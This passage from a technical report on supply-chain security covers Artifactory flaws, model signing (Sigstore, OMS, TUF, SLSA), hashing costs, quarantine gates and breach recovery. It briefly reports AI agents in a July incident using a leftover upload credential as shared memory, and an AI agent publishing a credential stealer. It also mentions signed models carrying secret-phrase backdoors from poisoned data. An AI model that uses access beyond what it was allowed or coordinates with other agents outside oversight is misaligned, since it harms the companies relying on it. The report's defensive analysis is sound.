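The earlier figures also depended heavily on a few security teams. Of the 20 older advisories, seven credit Michelin's team and five credit Apple's. If those two teams had worked on other software, the table might have had only eight entries before July 2026, and Artifactory would have looked safer despite having the same flaws.

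AI tools have made it much easier to search for such flaws. NetSPI reconstructed Artifactory's code from the published program and used Anthropic's Claude to study it. PentesterLab's *Ruby gadgets, an AI-found Artifactory hack, and the AI pipeline* (2026) describes a researcher who took a prompt written for finding flaws in WordPress, changed the name to Artifactory and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Four hours later, Codex returned a complete chain of flaws that would let someone without an account run code on the server.

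JFrog calls AI models "extraordinary zero-day discovery engines". Evidence from outside researchers supports this explanation, though it also suits the company by shifting attention from the flaws to the new ways of finding them. It is less clear how many of the 43 flaws AI found, because a credit to an OpenAI researcher doesn't show whether the researcher, a model, or both found the flaw.

Changes in what JFrog publishes, and when, explain a smaller part of the increase. At least six of the flaws had fixes in releases older than the July ones, so JFrog published those advisories some time after fixing the flaws. Excluding those six would still leave 37. The older record is also incomplete. JFrog's *Artifactory Fixed Security Vulnerabilities* includes critical flaws without CVE numbers from releases before the table begins. One of them could let an unauthorized user send commands under another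 user's identity.

The severity ratings give no sign that JFrog inflated the count by starting to publish trivial flaws. It rated 18 of the 43 new flaws (42%) High or Critical, compared with 7 of the 20 older ones (35%). These are JFrog's own ratings, however, so a change in how strictly the company rates flaws would not be visible in them.

The most likely explanation is that several capable teams searched the same program at about the same time, with much better tools than earlier researchers had. As of November 22, JFrog's table still had no entries dated after August 28. The researchers may have found most of what their tools could detect, or moved on to other software.

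## Signatures and provenance records that clients can check

An attacker who can change the files a repository serves can usually also change their digests, as in one of Oligo's attacks on Artifactory. To detect a tampered file, the client needs evidence that the server couldn't have produced.

A lockfile is evidence of this kind if the law firm's engineers keep it outside the repository. But it covers only versions that somebody has already recorded, so with every update the engineers have to decide whether a new digest belongs to a good file. With signatures, the firm decides once which publisher it trusts and can then check future releases. The publisher's signing key never has to be on the repository server, so an intruder there can delete or replace a signature but can't sign a file as the publisher.

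Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues argue in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) that model hubs urgently need signatures. Without them, users have no proof that the weights they receive are the ones the publisher uploaded. A hub insider or anyone with a stolen account token could swap a model. Researchers had already found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face tokens.

### Signing a model with three files

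Suppose a model's folder contains `config.json`, `model.safetensors` and `tokenizer.json`. Signing and checking it takes six steps:

1. The publisher computes a digest of each file.
2. The publisher lists the file names and digests in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest.
4. The publisher records the signature in a public log and uploads it with the model.
5. The client checks the signature, the signer's identity and the proof that the log contains the entry.
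6. The client computes the digests of the files it received and compares them with the manifest.

Signing the manifest amounts to signing a single digest of the whole folder:

*D* = H(*n*₁ ‖ *d*₁ ‖ *n*₂ ‖ *d*₂ ‖ *n*₃ ‖ *d*₃), where *d*ᵢ = H(*F*ᵢ)

*F*ᵢ is the content of a file, *n*ᵢ is its name, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining texts end to end. Real formats also mark where each entry ends, so nobody can move characters from a name into a digest.

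Now an intruder on the repository server replaces the weights. With invented and shortened digests, the client sees this:

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest the client computes |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | 3fa1… | 3fa1… |
| `model.safetensors` | 91c7… | 5be8… |
| `tokenizer.json` | d20e… | d20e… |

The second row doesn't match, so the client rejects the model. If the intruder also changes the manifest entry to 5be8…, *D* changes and the publisher's signature no longer verifies. The client would also catch an extra file such as `loader.py`, provided it compares the whole folder with the manifest. One signature for the folder also prevents an intruder from combining the weights of one release with the configuration of another, which separate file signatures would allow.

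The intruder has three better options. They can sign the altered manifest themselves, which produces a valid signature from the wrong person. They can delete the signature and hope the client accepts unsigned models. Or they can restore last year's folder with its genuine signature, and then every comparison succeeds.

### Sigstore and its public log

Older signing systems required publishers to look after a secret key for years, and few did. PyPI once accepted signatures made with PGP, an encryption program, but dropped them because few projects used them and many of the signatures couldn't be verified. Hugging Face lets publishers sign commits with similar keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies in which this feature was used for fewer than 2% of models. Those signatures were also awkward to check independently. In an undated forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, Hugging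 Face told a user that it had no common location for publishers' public keys.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher's computer creates a new key pair, and the publisher logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that links the public key to that account and is typically valid for about ten minutes. The publisher signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log. The publisher can then delete the secret key.

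Rekor is an append-only log, so entries can be added but not changed or removed. The digests of its entries form the bottom of a tree, and each digest above them is computed from the two below it, up to a single root. Rekor proves that an entry is in the log by supplying the neighboring digests along the path from that entry to the root, about 30 digests for a log with a billion entries. The publisher stores this proof beside the model, with the signature and certificate.

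The idea of a public signature log comes from web certificates. After attackers broke into DigiNotar, a certificate issuer, in 2011, browser makers and others built public logs where website owners can look for certificates they never requested. A model publisher can likewise search Rekor for signatures made in its name. The log doesn't stop an attacker from signing as the publisher, and it reveals the misuse only if somebody checks. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for a preview version of a model-signing tool, advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity.

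The law firm's GPU machine can't reach Rekor, but it probably doesn't need to. Meiklejohn and colleagues verified signatures entirely offline, using the proof stored with the model. The machine does need Sigstore's public keys, which somebody has to bring in from outside and keep up to date.

### Knowing whom to expect

The firm also has to tell the client whose signature to accept. Red Hat's tool requires both an identity, such as an email address, and the service that verified it. It has no default, because only the user can know who should have signed a particular model. Without an expected signer, the client would accept any valid signature, including the intruder's.

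Engineers could look up the publisher's identity on the model's page, but an attacker who controls the hub can edit that page. The instructions in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* have a similar weakness. Users download a model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate from NGC, the company's own model catalog, so an attacker who took over NGC could replace all three. A firm that had saved the certificate a year earlier and compared it with a copy from another source would notice the replacement.

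A valid signature can also come from the wrong organization. The attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter could have validly signed it as `Open-OSS`, and an engineer who mistook that account for OpenAI's would probably have accepted the signature.

### Which hubs and vendors sign models

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signed models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the format stores the manifest and signature in a separate file, so publishers don't have to change or repackage the model. A manifest can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. Publishers can sign with a company certificate, with an ordinary key or through Sigstore.

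NVIDIA has signed all of its own models on NGC since March 2025. Its instructions for verifying the signatures use a company certificate and don't mention a public log, so outsiders may have no easy way to notice if somebody misuses NVIDIA's signing key.

OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a Google prototype that signs each model during upload to Kaggle, under the uploader's Kaggle identity. Publishers do nothing extra, which should help adoption, given how few people signed commits on Hugging Face. But automatic signing gives up some protection, because a thief with a stolen upload token could get a malicious model signed as the account's owner. If the hub vouches for its users' identities, someone who controls the hub could also sign as any of them. Rekor would still record these signatures, so the real owners could discover them afterwards.

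Fewer organizations check signatures than create them. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that checking signatures at deployment was still manual. He proposed building the check into KServe, a system for running models on Kubernetes, but the proposal was still under review. A separate Kubernetes add-on can check signed models after they are downloaded, if an administrator installs it and marks the workloads it should cover.

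### Old versions and The Update Framework

An attacker who restores last year's signed model gets past every check described so far. Kliukovkin notes that a client that checks only the signer accepts anything that signer has ever signed, including a different model, so he wants the client's policy to name the model and, where possible, the version. Restoring an old model works against jobs that ask for the latest version, but not against jobs that pin an exact digest.

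The Update Framework, or TUF, addresses this problem. It grew out of work by Samuel, Mathewson, Cappos and Dingledine, who in 2010 studied how an update system could survive the theft of some of its keys. TUF divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys and expiry date. Typical settings look like this:

| Role | What it signs | Where the key is | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles | Offline, split among several people | A year |
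| Targets | The names, sizes and digests of the artifacts | Offline | Months |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the targets files | On the server | Days |
| Timestamp | The digest of the latest snapshot | On the server | A day |

A client starts with a trusted copy of the root file. It fetches the timestamp, which leads to the snapshot, then to the targets file and finally to the artifact. At each step it checks the signature and the expiry date, and it rejects any version number lower than one it has seen before.

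Suppose an intruder controls the server's files but has none of the keys. If they hide a security fix on Monday, the timestamp expires by Tuesday night, and clients report an error instead of quietly installing the old version. If the intruder also steals the two keys kept on the server, they can issue new timestamps and hide the fix until the targets file expires. They still can't introduce a false artifact, because the targets key is offline.

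Version numbers protect a client from old files only if it has stored the last version it accepted. The law firm's jobs start on clean machines, so a job might accept an old targets file that hasn't expired yet. The firm could prevent this by keeping the latest TUF files outside the job and copying them in at the start. The machine's clock also has to be right, since a machine whose clock is a month behind will accept files that expired up to a month ago.

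Sigstore distributes its own public keys through TUF, and Python's PEP 458 proposes TUF for PyPI's index. An OMS signature has no expiry date like the one in TUF metadata. Kliukovkin's design does not settle how recent a signed model must be.

### Attestations on PyPI and npm

A signature on a package shows who signed it. An attestation adds a signed statement about the package, such as which source code and which automated workflow produced it. PyPI has accepted attestations since November 2024 and had more than 20,000 when it announced the feature (PyPI, 2024). npm supports them too. Google's deps.dev website displays attestations from both registries (Martin-Jones, *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*).

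Attestations on PyPI build on trusted publishing, which already gives the release workflow a short-lived identity. The workflow can use that identity to get a certificate from Sigstore. Sigstore reports that projects using trusted publishing and the standard GitHub tool produce attestations by default, with no keys to manage.

By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing, which accounted for more than 20% of the files uploaded that year (PyPI, 2025). Its share grew even as total uploads rose from 241,000 files in February 2024 to 377,000 in October 2025 (PyPI, 2025). Attestations depend on trusted publishing, so most files uploaded in 2025 probably had none. Adopters outside PyPI and npm include the Mac package manager Homebrew and Maven Central, according to Sigstore.

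The law firm would therefore lose many of its dependencies if it refused every package without an attestation, but it can refuse a package that used to have one and no longer does. Python's newer lockfile format, `pylock.toml`, can record attestation data for this purpose. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* discusses a project whose attackers uploaded malicious releases directly to PyPI. Had the project been using attestations, the malicious releases would have lacked them, and people whose lockfiles recorded attestations would have noticed.

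PyPI supplies attestations through a separate interface, but installers or users have to verify them. On npm, users can check signatures with `npm audit signatures`, but only after the packages are on the machine.

### The SLSA levels

An attestation is only as reliable as the system that produced it. SLSA, pronounced "salsa", is a set of industry guidelines that organizations can adopt one step at a time. For builds, it has three levels above zero:

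- **Level 1.** A record of how the package was built exists, but it may be unsigned and easy to forge. It mainly helps people find mistakes.
- **Level 2.** A hosted build service creates and signs the record, so a developer can't forge it on a laptop.
- **Level 3.** The build service also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own code.

SLSA Build Level 3 would have required the build service to prevent the cache poisoning behind the TanStack attack. Because the malware ran inside the approved workflow, it could have requested a genuine certificate from Sigstore in that workflow's name, and a client checking the signer and the workflow would have found nothing wrong.

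A client can require a certain SLSA build level, but even level 3 doesn't show that the source code is harmless. If an attacker gets malicious code into a project's main branch, a well-protected build service will still build it and accurately record where it came from. Version 1.2 of SLSA added a separate track for how projects protect their source code.

Accurate records are still useful after an attack. When attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition, responders could trace the malicious activity because the project used trusted publishing and attestations, according to Martin-Jones.

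### The cost of hashing large models

Almost all of the cost of checking a signed model comes from hashing its files. In tests by Meiklejohn and colleagues, verifying the signature itself added about 6 milliseconds. Their tool splits large files into chunks, 1 GB each by default, so that many processor cores can work at once. It then computes

H(H(*C*₁) ‖ H(*C*₂) ‖ … ‖ H(*C*ₙ))

where *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are the chunks. On a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory, the tool hashed the 48 GB repository of a model called gemma-7b in 1.7 seconds. Llama-3.1-405B, whose repository is 2.3 TB, took 32 minutes. It is 48 times larger but took over 1,100 times as long, because it didn't fit in memory and the server had to read it from disk.

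A client can avoid that second read by hashing the data as it arrives. Kliukovkin measured both methods with a 140 GB file. The download alone took 37 minutes. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1%, but hashing afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes. Speed is therefore a poor reason to skip the check on a new download, as long as the client hashes the data during the download.

A job that loads its model from its own disk can't hash the weights during a download, so hashing adds to its startup time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) address this in *Sentry* by hashing models on the GPU. Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the results in a tree. The largest model they tested, GPT2-XL with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU. The fastest version of Sentry was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, depending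 on the model and hash function.

The 269-fold speedup is for SHA-3, which CPUs compute slowly. With the more common SHA-256, the speedup on the same GPU was at most 30-fold. The comparison also used a simple CPU program that hashes data in sequence, whereas Meiklejohn and colleagues got very high speeds from CPUs by hashing in parallel. Sentry's advantage over a good parallel program is probably much smaller. Sentry is most useful where data goes straight from storage to the GPU, because the CPU then never handles the weights and can't hash them in transit.

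Sentry checks the weights once they are in the GPU's memory, so if they came from a pickle file, any malicious code in that file could already have run. The check covers only the weights, so the firm would need a separate signature for the tokenizer and chat template.

Sentry can check training data as well. Training programs shuffle their data, which would change an ordinary digest, so Sentry adds up the digests of the individual items:

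*L* = h(*M*₁) + h(*M*₂) + … + h(*M*ₖ) mod *q*

*M*₁ to *M*ₖ are the items, h gives each item's digest as a list of numbers, and "mod *q*" keeps every number below a fixed limit. The total is the same whatever the order of the items. With small batches of images, checking took 13% of the data-processing time on the GPU and 41% on the CPU. For text, it took 5% and 76%. However, Sentry can compute the total only after it has processed every item, so a model may complete a full pass over altered data before the check fails.

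### Genuine signatures on bad models

Signatures can't show that a model is safe. Meiklejohn and colleagues write that a signature gives users no information about what a model does or how it was made. A publisher can sign a model that misbehaves when its input contains a secret phrase, whether the publisher planted that behavior or an attacker caused it by altering the training data. Google (2025) assumes in its claims for signing that the training systems are "trustworthy and not compromised". If an intruder changes the weights before the publisher signs them, every client will accept the altered weights.

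Signatures can also leave out files that affect the model's behavior. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested the common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, and found that attackers could still use unsigned templates and settings. Signing the whole release and checking it before use would prevent the attack.

Many people run a different file from the one the original publisher signed. To fit a model on an ordinary computer, someone, usually not the original publisher, quantizes it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, often in the GGUF format. That person can sign the new file, but that signature shows only who made it, not whether they made it faithfully from the signed weights.

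The best check is to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Debian can reproduce over 96% of its packages this way in its main test. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. The source weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them, but no repository described the build environment, for which GGUF has no field.

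The environment matters because some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. This tiny difference can change the stored bytes. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four repositories and, using only the published information, reproduced none of the 4-bit files they tried. Once they supplied the compiler setting and, for some models, the number of bits used for each part, they matched seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors.

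The problem looks fixable, because a single compiler setting made all the tested systems agree and worsened the model's text predictions by only 0.06% on a standard measure. But an exact match only rules out tampering during quantization. If the original weights are malicious, a correct conversion preserves the malicious behavior.

### Signatures behind an internal repository

The law firm's job gets everything through Artifactory, so signatures have to pass through it too. An OMS signature is an ordinary file in the model's folder, and a mirror normally delivers it with the rest. Container registries often store a signature as a separate object attached to the image. If an engineer copies only the image to an internal registry, the signature stays behind. Similarly, if a proxy copies PyPI's files and index but not its separate attestation interface, clients can't get the attestations through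 the proxy.

A repository can also replace signatures. For a registry other than npm's own, the npm client gets the public keys from that registry. An intruder who can change the keys there can make forged packages pass the signature check, which is one reason Oligo's finding about Artifactory's internal files was serious. If the firm converts a model to another format before storing it, the original signature no longer matches the new files, so the firm has to sign them itself with a key it keeps off the Artifactory server.

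Kliukovkin argues that a check must stop the job if the signature is missing or the checking program crashes, because an attacker who controls storage can easily delete a signature. Engineers will be tempted to let unsigned models through when signatures go missing for the ordinary reasons above. A mode that only warns is useful while a team is switching over, but Kliukovkin doesn't count it as protection. The strict rule lets the same attacker stop every new job by deleting signatures, and he accepts this drawback.

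The firm also gets the program that checks signatures through Artifactory. NVIDIA recommends installing it with pip's hash-checking mode. PyPI's page for Red Hat's version shows that Red Hat uploaded it without trusted publishing, so anyone installing that release should get its digest from a separate source.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every model must pass before a company trains with it or deploys it. Publishers would sign two sets of claims, each tied to the digest of the exact files. Training claims cover, for example, the data, code, software versions and settings used. Release claims cover the file format, any included code, scan results and the permissions the model needs. The gate checks the claims, scans the files and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model.

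In one example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing, so the team can ask the publisher for a signature or convert the weights to a safer format. If the model contacts unknown servers during a trial run in a sandbox, the gate blocks it.

Tan and colleagues have published a design and a test plan, but no measurements yet. They intend to count how often the gate stops harmless models and how often staff make exceptions. Those numbers will matter because so few publishers sign anything. If the firm's gate quarantined every model without signed claims, it would hold back most of the Hub, and somebody would have to review each model by hand. A signed claim can also be false. The signature on a training claim identifies who said the data was clean, so the firm has someone to hold responsible, but the gate can't inspect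 the data itself.

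## Limiting the damage from a compromised repository

Signatures help a client reject an altered file, but they don't stop an intruder on the repository server from reading private models, using the server's network connections or taking the credentials it holds. The extent of this damage depends mostly on how the company set up the server and the surrounding network.

In September 2026 the security company Wiz reported that attackers were exploiting three flaws in Artifactory (Smith, 2026, *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches*). Several groups were independently using a login bypass that gives outsiders administrator access. Others gained the same access by combining two lesser flaws. Once inside, attackers installed backdoors, plugins that run code on the server, and web shells, which are pages that accept remote commands.

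### Accounts and tokens

Anonymous access should be off unless a company has a good reason for it. JFrog's *Prevent Inadvertent Software Supply Chain Exposures When Allowing Public Access* gives the example of letting the public download software that the company publishes, but a separate server can handle those downloads. On a server that holds anything private, anonymous access can let anybody use a flaw that would otherwise require an account. For example, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65924* (2026), someone without an account could exploit the SSRF flaw in Terraform repositories wherever the repository allowed anonymous access.

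Oligo also recommends turning off anonymous access where nobody needs it, particularly on shared or internet-facing servers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. For customers who couldn't immediately patch the 2024 cache poisoning flaw, BeyondMachines suggested removing only the anonymous account's Deploy/Cache permission on remote repositories, which would stop anonymous requests from adding files to the cache.

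Turning off anonymous access isn't enough, because one of the flaws in Wiz's report made the server issue tokens for the anonymous user even with that access turned off. Administrators should also remove the anonymous user's permissions, which makes such a token less useful. Attackers could still have used the second flaw to raise the token's permissions, so the company also has to limit who can connect to the server.

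Each workload should have its own short-lived credential. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), Google's guidance on supply chain attacks, recommends replacing permanent tokens in automated systems with ones that expire within minutes. The platform that starts a job gives it a signed statement of the job's identity, which the job exchanges for a token. For people's own access tokens, the guidance suggests a maximum of seven days.

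If a thief steals one job's token, the company can identify the job from the server's log and cancel the token without stopping the other jobs. Expiry helps protect tokens left in old log files or container images, but it does little against malware inside the job, which can use the token immediately, as the TanStack malware did.

Most consumers of a repository only need to read from it. The law firm's training job reads packages and a base model at the start and uploads new weights at the end, so the firm could issue two tokens. The first would be read-only. The platform would create the second only after training ends, and a separate upload program would use it to add a new version in one location, without being able to overwrite an old one. A malicious package running during training would then have no write token to steal.

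Jobs also shouldn't all be able to upload to the same place. One compromised job could leave a file there for the others to load, perhaps carrying an attack from a test machine into production. JFrog reports that AI agents in OpenAI's July incident used a leftover upload credential as a shared memory, and it advises companies to assume that an agent will find and use any resource it can reach. That assumption is also sensible for human intruders, and it is a good reason to follow Oligo's advice to review which users and service accounts have repository access.

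### Connections into and out of the server

The login bypass required only a network connection to Artifactory. Keeping the server off the public internet protects it from automated scans, but The Stack warns that an attacker may already control another machine inside the company. A firewall should therefore accept connections only from machines that use the repository, and accept administrator logins only from a few of those. Any reverse proxy in front of the server should remove or overwrite the two headers that Oligo used to insert false addresses into package indexes.

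The company needs an allowlist of the outside addresses that the server may contact. Artifactory's settings already name its outside sources, but the SSRF flaws let users get around those settings. A separate firewall still works when Artifactory's own check fails. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend firewall rules that allow only listed destinations, partly because a backdoor usually has to contact its owner for instructions.

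The allowlist should also cover DNS lookups, because the fake torchtriton package sent stolen data out through them. But an allowlist can't prevent misuse of an approved address. The credential stealer that an AI agent published in November uploaded what it found to Hugging Face, which the law firm's server has to reach. Blocking uploads while allowing downloads would require a proxy that can decrypt the traffic, and that proxy would be an attractive target.

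Clients connect to the repository, so it also needs to open few connections to other internal machines, normally only to its database, its file storage, the company login service and the place where it sends its logs. Blocking its connections to all other internal machines would keep an SSRF flaw from exposing the services on them. On a rented cloud machine, the block should also cover the provider's metadata address, from which a program can often obtain the machine's cloud credentials.

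Vanderlee and Carrera report that the group behind several 2026 attacks on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub tried to move from compromised AI software into victims' wider networks. The group sold stolen data or worked with extortion groups, so even a company with no valuable models could be worth attacking.

### Private weights on a separate server

A cache of public packages needs much broader access than a store of private weights. The cache has to contact the internet, process files written by strangers and serve nearly every developer. Perhaps only a training job and a few serving machines need the weights. If both are on one Artifactory server, an intruder who gets in through the cache can reach the weights and send them out over the server's existing internet connection.

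A weight server with no remote repositories also avoids some flaws, such as the 2024 cache poisoning flaw and the SSRF flaw in Cargo repositories. Maintaining a second server is extra work, but it can be simple, with one format and no plugins. It needs its own administrator accounts and keys, since otherwise an intruder who takes over the first server can log in to the second.

RAND, an American research organization, proposed broader protections in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, from level 1, meant to stop amateurs, to level 5, meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND urged AI companies to keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, give few people access and guard against insider threats.

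Some leading companies have since adopted parts of this. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's levels when it recommends protections for dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it required two people to authorize access to weights and had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. These are the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders can't easily judge how well the measures work.

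An outbound limit works because weights are so large. A file of 140 GB is 1.12 × 10¹² bits, and at 10 Mbit/s

1.12 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 112,000 seconds,

or about 31 hours, instead of 19 minutes at 1 Gbit/s. The limit protects smaller files much less:

| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter model, 2 bytes per weight | 140 GB | 31 hours |
| The same model, quantized to 4 bits per weight | 35 GB | 8 hours |
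| A small summarizing model | 2 GB | 27 minutes |
| An access token | Under 1 KB | Under a second |

The second row assumes the thief can run the conversion inside the network before sending the file. The limit also has to apply to the network's total outgoing traffic, because ten connections at 10 Mbit/s each would cut 31 hours to about three. Machines inside the network can still load the model at full speed.

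The delay is useful only if somebody notices the theft in time. Suppose the weight server normally sends almost nothing outside, and an alarm sounds once it has sent 5 GB in a day. At 10 Mbit/s the alarm would sound after 67 minutes. By then the thief would have less than 4% of the large model but all of the small one, which is closer to what the law firm owns. A patient thief could also avoid the alarm by sending 4 GB a day, and would have the large model in 35 days. For a small model, cutting the server off from the internet is much better protection than slowing its connection.

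### Admitting outside artifacts

A company can also require packages and images to come from internal repositories that it monitors, and hold new releases there until somebody has checked them. Vanderlee and Carrera call this a quarantine gate and suggest holding JavaScript packages for at least 24 hours. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript package with more than 100 million downloads a week, and npm removed them within three hours.

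In Artifactory, the law firm could build such a gate from two repositories. The first would be a remote repository that fetches from the Hub and that only reviewers can read. They would scan each new model, load it in a sandbox with no network connection, and record its digests. They would then copy it to a local repository, the only one that training jobs can read. Handling packages the same way would also prevent dependency confusion, because a job's request would never reach PyPI. The gate works only if clients have no other source. Vanderlee and Carrera point out that a Python project that still downloads directly from PyPI skips the waiting period and the checks.

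A firm can't review everything by hand, because a package like `transformers` brings many others with it. Brandes offers a rule for deciding how strict to be. Besides the identity score *I*, the Custody Envelope Threshold gives an artifact three more scores from 0 to 3:

- *A*, authority, is how much the artifact can affect where it runs.
- *G*, ingress, is how well the company controls the route by which it arrives.
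- *R*, revocation, is how quickly and completely the company can withdraw it.

A company should admit the artifact directly only if

min(*I*, *G*, *R*) ≥ *A*.

The rule uses the lowest score because strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, if a pinned model turns out to be malicious, nobody may be able to list the machines it is on.

The law firm's training job has access to internal data, so the base model would score about 2 for authority. The pinned commit gives it 2 for identity, and delivery through Artifactory gives it 2 for ingress. But if the staff can remove a bad model only by hand, from the places they know about, revocation scores 1 and the model fails. The firm could add a central way to block the model, or reduce its authority by running it on harmless test data. Brandes counts restricting a model to experiments as a form of quarantine, so a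 model can stay in quarantine indefinitely and still be useful.

Nobody had tested the method when the paper appeared in June 2026. Brandes scored the examples himself and had registered a plan for a pilot study of 40 to 60 cases, but had not yet coded any. The pilot is meant to test whether different people give the same scores, and whether the rule predicts how institutions treat artifacts better than always guessing the most common treatment. Even a good result wouldn't show that companies following the rule have fewer breaches. The rule is still useful as a checklist, mainly because it makes a company consider, before admitting an artifact, how it would withdraw it.

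### Recovering after a breach

Patching a vulnerability doesn't take back what attackers have already obtained or undo what they have changed. GajShield reports that the security company watchTowr saw attackers creating administrator tokens for themselves within days of the login bypass becoming public. The server accepts these tokens as ordinary logins, and patching doesn't automatically cancel them.

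The Stack lists signs of an attack. One is an administrator token with no expiry date that nobody remembers creating. Another is a request to join the server's services signed with a key whose identifier begins `e3b0c442`, the start of the SHA-256 digest of an empty string. A log line in which the server adds that key is weaker evidence. Unpatched servers trusted the blank key by default, so the line shows that the server was vulnerable but not that anyone attacked it.

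How much the company has to replace depends on what the intruder could have done:

| What the intruder could do | What to do, besides installing the fix |
|---|---|
| Read files or settings | Replace every credential that was readable |
| Change cached files or indexes | Also clear the caches and fetch everything again |
| Act as administrator or run code | Also build a new server, and check or rebuild the company's own artifacts |

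Staff should first cut the compromised server off the network and save its logs and a copy of its disk. If they put new keys on a server that still has a backdoor, the attacker can steal those too. They can then cancel the old credentials at once, starting with those that work elsewhere, such as a Hugging Face token or a cloud key, and create replacements for the clean server. They should also replace user tokens, join keys and package signing keys, along with any credentials stored inside artifacts or build records, because NCSC-NL (2026), the Dutch government's cybersecurity center, warned that Artifactory flaws could expose confidential build secrets.

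Clearing a cache removes false files and indexes, and the server can then fetch good copies from the original sources. But it may also delete evidence of what the attacker changed and the firm's only copy of a model that its owner has since taken down. Moving the old cache to an isolated disk first avoids both losses. The firm can't fetch its own packages and models again from an outside source, so it has to compare them with digests stored elsewhere or rebuild them from source. If a fine-tuned model has no such digest, the firm might have to repeat the training.

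After an intruder has had administrator access, deleting only the tokens and files that staff find is risky. Wiz found several kinds of hidden access on compromised servers, and staff could easily miss one. Installing a fresh copy of the software on a new machine is safer, but a backup made after the break-in can restore the attacker's accounts or plugins. The firm should restore only the artifacts it has checked and recreate accounts and permissions from a trusted list.

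Staff next need to find out who received bad files. Suppose the law firm's server delivered an altered `transformers` package from Monday to Wednesday. Staff search the request log for that file and find three tokens, belonging to a training job, a developer's laptop and a machine that builds container images. They replace the credentials on all three and rebuild the machines. They then trace the images built since Monday, which may contain the altered package and run on machines that never requested it from Artifactory. pip's local cache can also supply later installations without a new log entry. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend keeping an inventory of what each image contains, which makes this search much shorter.

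The search also depends on an unaltered log, and an intruder with administrator access could change the log on the server. Artifactory should therefore send its logs to another system as it writes them, using a credential that can add entries but not delete them. JFrog describes an integration that collects audit and traffic logs from self-hosted and cloud servers. The firm using Artifactory should keep these logs for a long time, because an intruder may have used a flaw months before anyone published it. If ten jobs share one token, even a complete log may not show which job received the file.

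### Running the server or renting it

The main argument for a cloud service is faster patching. JFrog released fixes for the login bypass on August 28, 2026, and CISA listed the flaw as exploited five days later. *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day* (Bissett, 2026) reports that federal agencies had until September 5 to act. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) also warned of the attacks and urged users to update. A company that updates its servers once a month could easily have installed the fixes too late.

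Two weeks after the fix, Wiz found the login bypass still exploitable in 49% of the Artifactory installations it scanned. For the other two flaws, the shares were 62% after a month and 59% after six weeks. The newest flaw oddly has the lowest share, even though a server without July's fix should lack August's as well. Old versions may explain part of the difference. Bissett notes that JFrog's advisory lists versions 7.104 and older as neither affected nor fixed, so a scanner that relies on the advisory may report them as safe. If so, the true figure is higher than 49%.

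A company that runs its own server also has to keep upgrading it. According to JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, each version reaches end of life after 18 months. The oldest version with a fix for the login bypass, 7.111, reached end of life on October 23. Downloading a self-hosted release now requires a login, so whoever is on call should have a working one.

JFrog writes that it detects problems and immediately patches its cloud service for all customers, and that the speed of fixing flaws is now the leading factor in security. It sells that service, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its own account of the July incident also shows that a well-staffed customer can act quickly, since OpenAI had a fully patched self-hosted system in less than two days. Google has a commercial interest in its guidance too, which recommends several Google and Wiz products.

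A cloud customer gives up much of the control described above. The vendor decides which internal systems the server can reach, and its staff may be able to read private weights. After a breach, the customer can't copy the disk or build a new server, and has to rely on the vendor's investigation. Cloud servers may also receive new code, and any new flaws in it, first. The law firm's GPU machine, which has no route to the internet, would need either an internet route to the vendor's server or a private connection to it.

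A small firm without staff on call is probably safer using the cloud service for public packages, because the files aren't secret and fast fixes matter more than control. The GPU machine should then be able to reach only the vendor's address, with a token that doesn't permit uploads. The firm can instead keep private weights on a small server in its own network that never contacts the internet, where a late fix is less dangerous because far fewer people can reach the flaw.

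## How a flaw in a third-party tool is reported, fixed and published

People who know about a flaw usually keep it secret until the vendor has written a fix, because a public description would help attackers while customers still had no protection. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and the agreed period of secrecy is called an embargo.

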